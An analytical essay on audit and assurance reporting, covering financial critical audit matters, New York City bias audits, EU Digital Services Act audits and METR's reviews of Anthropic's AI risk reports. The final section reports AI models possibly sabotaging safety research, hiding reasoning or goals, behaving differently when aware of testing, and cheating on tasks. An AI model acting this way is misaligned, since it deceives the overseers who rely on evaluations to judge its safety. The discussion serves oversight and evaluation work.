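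An auditor who can't predict how a jury will react has a reason to choose tested wording, and possibly to keep it. In another experiment in Gold and Heilmann's review, Vinson and colleagues found that jurors judged auditors more harshly for removing a CAM before a misstatement was discovered, and most harshly when the auditor had reported the matter for several years. Repeating last year's CAM is therefore safer than dropping it. But auditors went on to drop CAMs, so this can't be the strongest influence on them.

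The typical auditor whom Griffith and colleagues questioned reported little or no concern about lawsuits and had not consulted a lawyer about CAMs. Caution may already have been built into the firms' writing guides, so that a partner who followed one could write a defensible paragraph without thinking about lawsuits. One guide warned auditors to be careful with the word "review", because readers might take it as a form of limited assurance. Another discouraged them from stating conclusions.

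### Templates and the fear of standing out

The evidence for copying is stronger because auditors describe it themselves. Of Griffith and colleagues' 30 participants, 97% mentioned keeping their CAMs similar to other people's. The researchers explain this with a theory from the study of organisations, which holds that people who don't know what a good result looks like tend to imitate one another. More than a third of the participants struggled to define a good CAM. Auditors have little reason to risk writing a CAM that stands out if nobody can tell whether it is better.

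The number of critical audit matters (CAMs) that auditors report shows how this works. One partner had six candidates and reported two. Some of the other four met fewer of the criteria, but the partner also knew that engagements were averaging 1.85 CAMs, so two "felt about right". On another audit, the team thought nothing qualified but reported one CAM anyway, to "stay out of the crosshairs of the PCAOB". In March 2019, shortly before the first CAMs were due, the PCAOB's guidance had repeated that it expected at least one in most audits. The PCAOB wanted reports to differ from one another, but auditors treated this prediction as a minimum, and only 10 companies had no CAMs in the first year.

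Firms' procedures also made it easier to keep old text than to write new text. At one firm, the national office read every CAM in the first year. In the second year, only teams that had changed their CAMs significantly had to go through that review. This was a sensible way to save effort, but it gave busy partners a good reason to keep the old wording.

Some boilerplate came from the firms' instructions. When the PCAOB examined the methods of 10 large firms before the rule took effect, it found instructions to put generic language about testing internal controls in every CAM, and asked for a correction. Writing guides encouraged auditors to stay close to the standard's wording. A partner in one national office admitted that people sometimes wrote a CAM to match a similar company's even "when it's not directly on point".

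Other research supports these accounts. In *Unique Like Everyone Else*, a smaller field study, nearly all the partners said they had tried to avoid "sticking out". Yu and Hollie's *Second-Year Evidence on the AS 3101 Critical Audit Matters Disclosure* (2020) found that audit firms' average numbers of CAMs moved closer to the overall average in the second year.

Anding, Blay and Bozanic (2026), in *Not All Critical Audit Matters (CAMs) Are the Same*, found that the market reacted more strongly to first-year CAMs with unusual topics and wording, especially when the CAMs were more specific or investors had less information about the company. Some of these CAMs may have confused people, so a larger reaction isn't always a better-informed one. By the second year, CAMs had become less distinctive on every measure, which the researchers describe as "a trend toward boilerplate disclosures". Auditors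 seem to have been moving away from the CAMs that investors were most likely to notice.

The best evidence against the influence of templates comes from Britain. In *Audit Partner Style in Key Audit Matter Reporting Decisions*, Rousseau and Zehms (2020) studied 2,819 annual audit reports by 275 partners at 11 firms. Knowing the firm improved their predictions of the number, variety and language of key audit matters (KAMs) by 2% to 5%, and also knowing the partner improved them by another 11% to 22%. If firms' templates dictated the text, the partner shouldn't matter so much.

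This shows that partners have room to write differently, and Rousseau and Zehms see it as a reason to worry less about boilerplate. But they measure a partner's style by what stays the same when the partner moves from one client to another. A reader who notices that a partner always writes four long key audit matters has learned about the partner, not the company. A partner's habits can therefore be as uninformative as a firm's template, and they are harder to recognise.

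### What clients pay for and what they see first

Suslava told CFO Dive that auditors "have incentives to minimize these disclosures", since their clients pay them. Even without a threat to change auditors, an auditor who isn't paid for the time that tailored writing takes will naturally look for the quickest acceptable version. Most of Griffith and colleagues' participants did not bill for their work on CAMs, and one complained that clients were "willing to pay precisely zero" for it.

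British clients don't seem to avoid auditors who disclose more, however. Rousseau and Zehms found that partners with a strong tendency to report more KAMs, or more varied ones, charged 8% to 12% more than those with a weak tendency. Experienced partners may both write more and charge more, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that clients pay auditors to disclose less.

Clients can also influence the text by commenting on drafts. Some partners in Griffith and colleagues' study remembered only slight changes, but another described "a lot of wordsmithing", mostly by management and its lawyers. The typical participant reported no disagreements with the client and no change in the number or nature of the CAMs. Clients may have had little influence, or auditors may have left out anything contentious before sharing the draft. One participant said audit committees relaxed once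 they saw from real examples how little detail CAMs contained.

A more revealing report could make an audit harder because managers may tell the auditor less. Gold and Heilmann describe an experiment by Cade and Hodge (2014) in which managers shared less private information about their accounting choices if they expected the auditor to publish those choices. Managers who expected the auditor to publish only the audit procedures did not hold back. This may help explain why CAMs contain so many procedures and so few findings. PCAOB staff found no sign that the CAM requirement had inhibited communication between auditors and audit committees, but people would have little reason to withhold information if CAMs reveal little.

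Specific wording can also improve managers' behaviour. In an experiment with 54 participants, Klueber and colleagues found that people manipulated earnings less when they expected a KAM with company-specific information. In *What Happens When Managers Are Informed?*, managers who knew that a CAM was coming made more aggressive estimates if they had a close relationship with the auditor, and less aggressive ones if the relationship was distant. Managers with a close relationship seemed to feel freer to make aggressive estimates because the CAM had already warned investors. These experiments are small, but they suggest that a close relationship with the auditor can undo some of a disclosure's potential benefit.

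Clients probably influence the report most by correcting errors before publication, which is entirely proper. When an auditor finds an error, it asks management to correct it, and management usually does. The auditor then gives the corrected accounts an unqualified opinion, the same one it gives a company whose first draft had no errors. Readers therefore see only the problems that the auditor and management failed to resolve.

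Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have careless managers. Careless managers make a serious error in 60% of draft accounts and careful ones in 10%, and the auditor catches every error. If management corrects them all, readers can't tell from the 100 clean reports which managers are careless. If each auditor also discloses whether management corrected a serious error, readers can learn something about the managers. Careless managers run 12 of the 20 companies with a correction and 8 of the 80 without one. A reader's estimate of the chance that a company's managers are careless therefore rises from 20% to 60% if there was a correction and falls to 10% if there wasn't.

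Hiding the correction does little harm to someone who only wants this year's figures, which are now right. It matters more to someone who relies on the company's next unaudited announcement. Auditors can report corrections, as Deloitte did for Intermediate Capital Group, but they rarely do.

*Assess, Assure and Inform* (Brydon, 2019), a review of auditing for the British government, found that many auditors told a company's audit committee much more than the standards required but did not share this with shareholders. The review recommended that auditors keep the pass-or-fail opinion and say more about differing estimates, perhaps as graded findings. It also recommended that they sometimes publish facts that the company hadn't. Often, then, the auditor has already written down the findings that would make a report more informative, and the obstacle is the decision about who gets to read them.

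### Which of these conditions hold for AI assessors

The comparison below is an inference from financial auditing, not evidence about how AI assessors behave.

| Pressure | What it depends on | Does the condition hold for AI assessors in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader penalty | Readers who compare reports, and a client that a frank one could hurt | Partly: developers have a lot to lose, but readers have few reports to compare |
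| Liability | A realistic threat of lawsuits | Unclear, with so little case law |
| Copying | Uncertainty about what a good report contains, and earlier reports to imitate | The uncertainty is there, but few models are |
| Client payment | An assessor who needs the client's money | Yes, wherever the developer hires the assessor |
| Correction before publication | A client that can fix problems before the final report | Yes, in at least some schemes |

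A developer with a frank, detailed assessment could easily look more dangerous than a competitor with a one-page certificate. Readers don't yet know how many findings are normal, so they can't tell whether five serious findings reflect a bad model or a thorough assessor. The penalty for frankness might be worse than in financial auditing until readers have more reports to compare.

**Liability.** If Kachelmeier and colleagues' results carry over to AI audits, a warning may protect an assessor from liability more on some questions than on others. The chance that a safeguard will fail is an uncertain measurement, so a specific warning might protect the assessor. Whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois act is closer to a categorical decision, for which a warning may offer little protection. Until courts decide some cases, lawyers will probably recommend cautious wording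 for both.

With few settled standards, assessors have less text to copy than financial auditors did, but more reason to copy whatever appears first. One participant in Griffith and colleagues' study, at a smaller firm that hadn't yet written its own guidance, "used every other firm's guidance". Accounting firms that enter the AI market could also bring their SOC 2 templates. The first few published reports and early official guidance may therefore have a lasting influence. For example, if Illinois officials said they expected most audits to find at least one deviation, nearly every audit might report exactly one.

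**Client payment.** Qualified assessors are scarce, so a developer that dislikes a report can't easily replace its assessor, which strengthens the assessor's position. But the accord has only six signatories, and a specialist that works for two of them could lose half its income by offending one. A large accounting firm could afford to lose either client. Some developers can also redact a report before publication, which gives them more direct control over the text than a company has over its auditor's CAMs.

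Companies already correct problems before AIUC-1 certificates are published, and readers probably lose more from this than they do in financial auditing. Once a company corrects an error in last year's accounts, that figure stays correct, but a repaired AI agent may still fail against a slightly different attack.

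## AI audits published under New York City and European Union law

Two laws already require companies to publish independent audits of automated systems, and these audits give some evidence of how the same pressures work outside finance. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose among job applicants. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, including the recommender systems that choose what people see. Neither law targets catastrophic risk, but under both, the audited company hires its own auditor, as developers will under the White House accord.

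### How a New York bias audit works

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also notify applicants and post a summary of the audit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary must include the data sources and the impact ratios for different groups.

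An impact ratio compares how often the tool selects people from one group with how often it selects people from the most successful group:

> selection rate = applicants selected from the group ÷ all applicants from the group
>
> impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

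| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 152 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 100 | 38 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

The ratio for Black women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look further. Women as a whole have a ratio of 0.91 compared with men, and Black applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.85 compared with White applicants, so an auditor who checked only sex and race separately would have found nothing below 0.8.

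Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so under this law an employer can post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The city was counting on applicants to read the figures and on employers to avoid embarrassing ones.

### What the ratios leave out

The biggest omission is validity, which is whether the people a tool selects would do the job better than those it rejects. With enough applicants, a tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to 1 for every group, even though it would be useless for hiring.

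The audit also covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so it wouldn't catch software that automatically rejects older applicants. The first algorithmic hiring case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, concerned such software.

Even the required numbers can have gaps. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable. In the posted audits collected for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), auditors used this rule to omit 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. One audit, by Holistic AI for the property company Lendlease, gave no impact ratios for race.

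Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, and several employers can pool their data for an audit. The resulting ratio may describe how the tool performs across all of them rather than how it treats applicants at the company that posted it. Wright and colleagues found 18 posted reports but only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted the same report as their vendor. These shared reports are boilerplate, even though they are full of numbers. Wright and colleagues think the law requires each employer's report to be unique.

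According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York City's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, two employees of the audit firm Eticas, also list data reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

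### Few employers posted anything

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes each. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Only 11 of the 391 had posted both documents in a form that complied with the law as the researchers interpreted it.

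Nobody outside the companies can know whether about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software, and only one might need an audit. When Wright's team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

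The researchers call this "null compliance." A missing audit isn't evidence of a violation, because the employer may have nothing to audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Still, other researchers had similar trouble finding audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only nineteen published in the law's first six months.

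The published audits reported mostly favorable results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

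Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, and only if the law is enforced. A posted ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect both whether a report appears and how its author words it.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 employers are hiring and 100 of them use a tool that the law covers. For 50 of those 100, the tool has a ratio below 0.8 for some group. Only 2 of these 50 employers post their audits, while 40 of the other 50 do. About 95% of the posted audits then show no ratio below 0.8, although half of the tools have one. An applicant who finds no audit learns almost nothing. Of the 958 employers without a posted audit, 48 use a tool with a low ratio, which is about 5%, the same share as among all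 1,000.

A posted audit can still help readers judge the employer that posted it, because it contains numbers that companies rarely volunteer. A reader learns more from "0.84 for Hispanic women" than from a certificate. But the students described their searches for audits as frustrating, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

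### The city found one problem and the state found 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law by acting on complaints. This suits the law poorly because the people it protects can rarely see violations. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one. They made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department enforcing the law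 had reviewed companies' bias audits inadequately and done little proactive enforcement, and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

The problems the state found are only potential ones, because its staff face the same uncertainty about which employers the law covers. But a gap of 17 to 1 suggests that the city missed problems that a more careful reader could see. Better enforcement could get more audits posted, but it wouldn't make them more valid.

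### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European law avoids the problem of null compliance because anyone can see which services must publish an audit. The European Commission designates the services that the law's toughest rules cover, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes a list of them. By December 2025, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their audits, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

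Article 37 of the act requires each of these platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. The Commission's delegated regulation sets detailed rules for these audits and divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into three parts, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes from a draft of the regulation. Inherent risk is the chance that a platform breaks a rule because of the nature of its service, control risk is the chance that its own controls miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

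For each duty under the act, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- Positive, if the platform complied.
- Positive with comments, if the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used.
- Negative, if the platform did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion in the same three categories, which is normally negative if any one conclusion is negative. If the opinion is less than positive, Article 37(4), as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report" and must justify rejecting any recommendation. It must publish both the audit report and its response, but can remove confidential information first.

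On paper this is a far better format than a certificate. The public sees the failures, the advice and the company's answer.

### Counting the conclusions

The latest full count covers the 2025 round and comes from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it isn't a disinterested judge of whether the audits work, but readers can easily check its counts against the published reports.

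| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

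Financial auditors give nearly every company a clean opinion and Digital Services Act auditors give nearly every company a negative one, so neither opinion helps readers much in distinguishing one company from another. A platform that sends some notices late can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores half the act.

The overall opinions are also inconsistent. In 2025 the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations. According to KPMG, X's auditor gave a negative opinion for the same reason, though it reached no negative conclusion on any single duty.

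The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may not mean that compliance improved. The percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so if an auditor gives no conclusion where it previously gave a negative one, the share of negatives falls even if the platform hasn't changed. The 2025 round also includes four platforms that weren't in the first.

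Comparing platforms by these percentages can be misleading. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 and had the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. But its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the act, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

When a duty is concrete, readers can learn specific facts that companies don't usually advertise. In 2025, auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave one platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design because of its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

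Recommender systems are the subject in these audits most obviously related to AI. The share of negative conclusions about them fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024, depending on the duty, to zero in 2025. The main duties are to explain in plain language what the system bases its choices on and to offer a version that doesn't profile the user. Auditors commented that many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight the factors behind those choices. An auditor can find that a platform complied with these duties without assessing whether its recommendations harm anyone.

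*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how EY, which audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG, which audited TikTok, handled this subject in the first round. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth, so a reader who sees the same conclusion on two platforms can't assume the auditors ran similar tests.

### Two auditors on X's risk assessments

The most open-ended duties are in Articles 34 and 35, which require each platform to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. This is the part of the act most like a frontier developer's risk report. In 2025, auditors gave only 32% of platforms a positive conclusion on the basic duty to assess these risks. They gave another 45% a positive conclusion with comments and 5% a negative one, and reached no conclusion for the remaining 18%.

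X, formerly Twitter, is a good case for comparing auditors because two firms examined the same duties there in consecutive years. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the audits.

FTI Consulting wrote the 2024 report and reached conclusions even though the Commission was already investigating X's handling of systemic risks. It was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but couldn't produce it for the auditor. FTI also objected that X had counted its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a way to reduce risk, without considering whether leaving them up also created risk.

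X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the next round.

BDO reached no conclusion on any duty that the Commission was investigating, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. In the first round of audits, auditors following the same practice reached no conclusions on the risk assessments of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

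X (2025) published an 86-page report with an appendix that lists BDO's tests and their results. It gives readers detail similar to that of a SOC 2 Type 2 report, except on the risk duties that the Commission is investigating. On those duties, readers learn only that there is an investigation, which the Commission had already announced in 2023.

The coalition argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. That is a fair reason for caution, and declining to conclude is better than giving an unsupported pass. But an auditor could still describe what its own tests found without giving a verdict. Albert suspects that the firms mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows these refusals.

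On 5 December 2025, soon after BDO's report came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, following an investigation that began in 2023. BDO's report had not given readers an independent view of X's compliance with those duties. When Albert wrote, the Commission had not settled the separate question of whether FTI was right about the risk assessments.

Of the 19 platforms with reports in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X replaced the harshest auditor of the first round with one whose industry group had said in advance when its members should stay silent. X may have had ordinary reasons to switch. The act doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules force companies to rotate theirs. X's switch is only one case, but it's the clearest example so far of how a company that pays for its own audit can change what the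 public reads.

After the fine, X promised to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The European Commission says an outside auditor will assess these changes and that X must fully implement any recommendations. X had no such obligation when it rejected FTI's recommendations.

### The same advice for different platforms

Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that most comments on systemic risk were vague and procedural. Auditors asked for clearer policies, more documentation or a more formal process.

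One duty requires a platform to assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress (KPMG), Booking.com (Deloitte) and Google Search (EY) all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. This advice could apply equally well to any of the three platforms, and none of the auditors said that a particular feature should have been assessed.

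The advice also carried over between years. In 2024, auditors commented on the risk assessments of half of the platforms, often because the platforms had no formal process. By 2025 most had a general framework, and auditors asked for more formal documentation, particularly for new products. This is some progress, but a platform can have perfect documentation and still assess its risks badly.

This evidence comes from people reading the reports, because studies have not yet applied the similarity measures used on CAMs. Some of the uniformity is harmless. KPMG (2025) found the first-round reports "generally consistent" in structure, which makes them easier to compare. But the recommendations were also generic. With no settled benchmark for a good assessment of systemic risk, most auditors checked the paperwork instead of making contestable judgments of their own.

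### What the auditors added to the platforms' own accounts

Platforms also have to publish their own risk assessments, so a plain positive audit conclusion adds only that an outsider agrees. Albert notes that researchers have found it hard to tell what methods and evidence the auditors used.

FTI's report on X adds more useful information because it tells readers that the company couldn't produce its assessment of data risks, which only someone with access could have known.

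The audits also revealed the criteria that platforms had been using. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes the auditors for being reluctant to interpret the law, but counts the platforms' own definitions of compliance among the useful disclosures. A reader who knows that a platform considers three weeks a prompt reply can discount the auditor's positive conclusion. However, using a platform's definitions also lets the company set part of its own test, much as developers will under the accord.

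Some of the 2026 reports are still missing, but the clearest disagreement in those published so far is between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The repeated finding is informative because readers can see that the auditor considered the company's defence and that the problem remains.

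FTI also had more guidance than it did when it audited X. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. They aren't binding, but they describe what the Commission expects, including age checks that rely on more than a visitor's own word. Most platforms now compare their practices with these guidelines. An auditor with an outside benchmark can call a company's reasoning inadequate without inventing the standard.

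ChatGPT will soon go through the same process. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and Gayed (2026), in *EU Tags ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox for Toughest DSA Tier*, reports that it has four months to comply with the stricter rules, including risk assessments and independent audits. No DSA audit of ChatGPT exists yet. The first one's conclusion on systemic risk will be worth reading closely, because the auditor will have to either decide what an adequate risk assessment looks like for a chatbot or, like most auditors in the first round, check that OpenAI has documented one.

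## What METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports told readers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit METR published outside reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on five occasions. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. Someone who read only those verdicts would learn little, because they were nearly identical. METR's reservations are much more informative, and they became more serious over the year.

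### October 2025: a grade for every claim

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". They examined nine ways this could happen, such as sabotage of safety research or of decisions in major governments. They also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

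For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers divided this case into 16 claims and graded each one for analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim. They also graded all but one for adequacy of information, meaning whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly or had left gaps it could easily fill. The grades were:

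| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Sufficient | No issues, or only minor ones that are unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion |
| Non-critical | At least one significant issue, but METR doesn't believe it significantly affects the key conclusion |
| Critical | At least one issue severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion |

METR stated whether it agreed with a claim separately from its grade for the information supporting that claim. For example, METR agreed that the danger of a model corrupting future models' training data added little risk, but it graded the information "non-critical" because Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of corrupting that data.

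METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two. Five claims received a "non-critical" grade for rigour, information or both, and none received a "critical" one. Readers can therefore see which parts of Anthropic's case METR found weakest, which a single verdict would not have shown.

However, the scale doesn't completely separate whether METR agrees with a conclusion from how well the report supports it. METR can give a "critical" grade only if the problem makes it disagree with the report's key conclusion. If METR believes the conclusion for reasons of its own, even a very poor argument gets a "non-critical" grade.

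### From 23 issues to 12

METR's published review contains 9 minor issues and 3 significant ones, down from 17 minor and 6 significant in an earlier draft. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments and answered some objections in conversation or in writing. A few of the 12 published issues were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23.

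The corrections presumably improved Anthropic's report, but because they came before publication, readers can't see how good the first draft was, as with a financial audit. METR at least gave the totals, which show that the draft had almost twice as many problems as the final version, but readers can't tell what most of those problems were.

Readers could see one correction that METR's questions prompted. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it trained and tested the models. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to avoid certain kinds of written reasoning,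 which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence about the model's goals. Readers also learned that Anthropic's first answer to an important question could be wrong, though nobody has suggested that the company meant to mislead anyone.

METR disclosed the limits of its own checks. It had planned to look for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but managed to interview only one. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These details let readers judge roughly how much weight to give METR's agreement.

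METR mainly disagreed with what Anthropic thought it could infer from a model's written reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have simple misaligned tendencies (tendencies to act against its developer's intentions) that it never wrote about. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and the possibility reduced METR's confidence only slightly.

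### March 2026: a separate review of the first version

Anthropic sent METR a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised version of the report on 3 March, and METR then reviewed both versions. METR advised readers to use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it.

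Publishing both reviews solved much of the problem with the pilot. If METR had reviewed only the March version, readers wouldn't have known which weaknesses Anthropic had fixed after an outsider pointed them out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February version, has an appendix listing every issue that METR later removed. Two of these issues were significant. Anthropic had focused on one stage of training as the source of dangerous goals, but METR thought other stages could produce them too. Anthropic also hadn't stated clearly and in testable terms which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

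The table compares the number of issues in the two rounds. The figures for the Opus 4.6 report are counts of the entries in METR's February review, excluding those METR later removed.

| Report | Before Anthropic's revisions | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |

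Twice as many significant issues remained the second time. Issues vary in importance, and METR may have become stricter, so this doesn't mean the case for Opus 4.6 was half as good. But METR's grades for the February version were also worse than the pilot's. It found significant issues with the rigour of 8 of 15 claims, compared with 3 of 16 in the pilot. It fully agreed with only 9 claims, mostly agreed with 5 and marked one "Uncertain". METR gave these grades before Anthropic made revisions, whereas it graded the pilot after revisions, which explains some of the difference. METR also renamed the middle grade from "non-critical" to "significant issue(s)", which readers are less likely to mistake for a pass.

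The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 very likely could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to find such goals. METR's main concern was evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how much it changed the results.

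METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have included that evidence in the report it sent on 11 February, so METR's agreement depended partly on what happened afterwards.

### What only the reviewers could add

Some of METR's most useful comments concern information that was already public. To argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a junior researcher, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which none of 16 participants thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR compared this with Anthropic's system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests. According to the card, three of the 16 had originally called such a replacement likely and two had thought it was already possible, but all five changed their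 answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding. But Anthropic seems to have questioned the people who gave worrying answers, and METR thought this might have pressured them to change their minds. A reader who is told "none of 16" should reach a rather different estimate from one who is told "five of 16, until we asked again". A careful reader could have found the second version without METR, but most people don't check one long technical document against another.

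Anthropic also told METR in private correspondence that one experiment on the model's ability to carry out covert tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. This slightly reduced METR's worry about that result, but made METR slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers should probably be slightly more suspicious of those experiments too.

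In its own tests, METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it hadn't used identical methods to look for cheating in the two models. The numbers are therefore weak evidence of a trend, but they show that undesirable behaviour still occurred in a model whose alignment assessment had been reassuring.

METR labelled three further issues "resolved by private correspondence". In one case, Anthropic had reported that the new model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier ones, and METR objected that nobody had explained why. Anthropic then gave an explanation that satisfied METR, but readers learn only that an informed outsider asked a sensible question and accepted the answer. That is useful if they trust METR's judgment, but they can't check that judgment.

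### May 2026: the right conclusion without enough evidence

The next review concerned the danger of AI automating research and development. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, doing this in any field. METR agreed but did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, offered answer options that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

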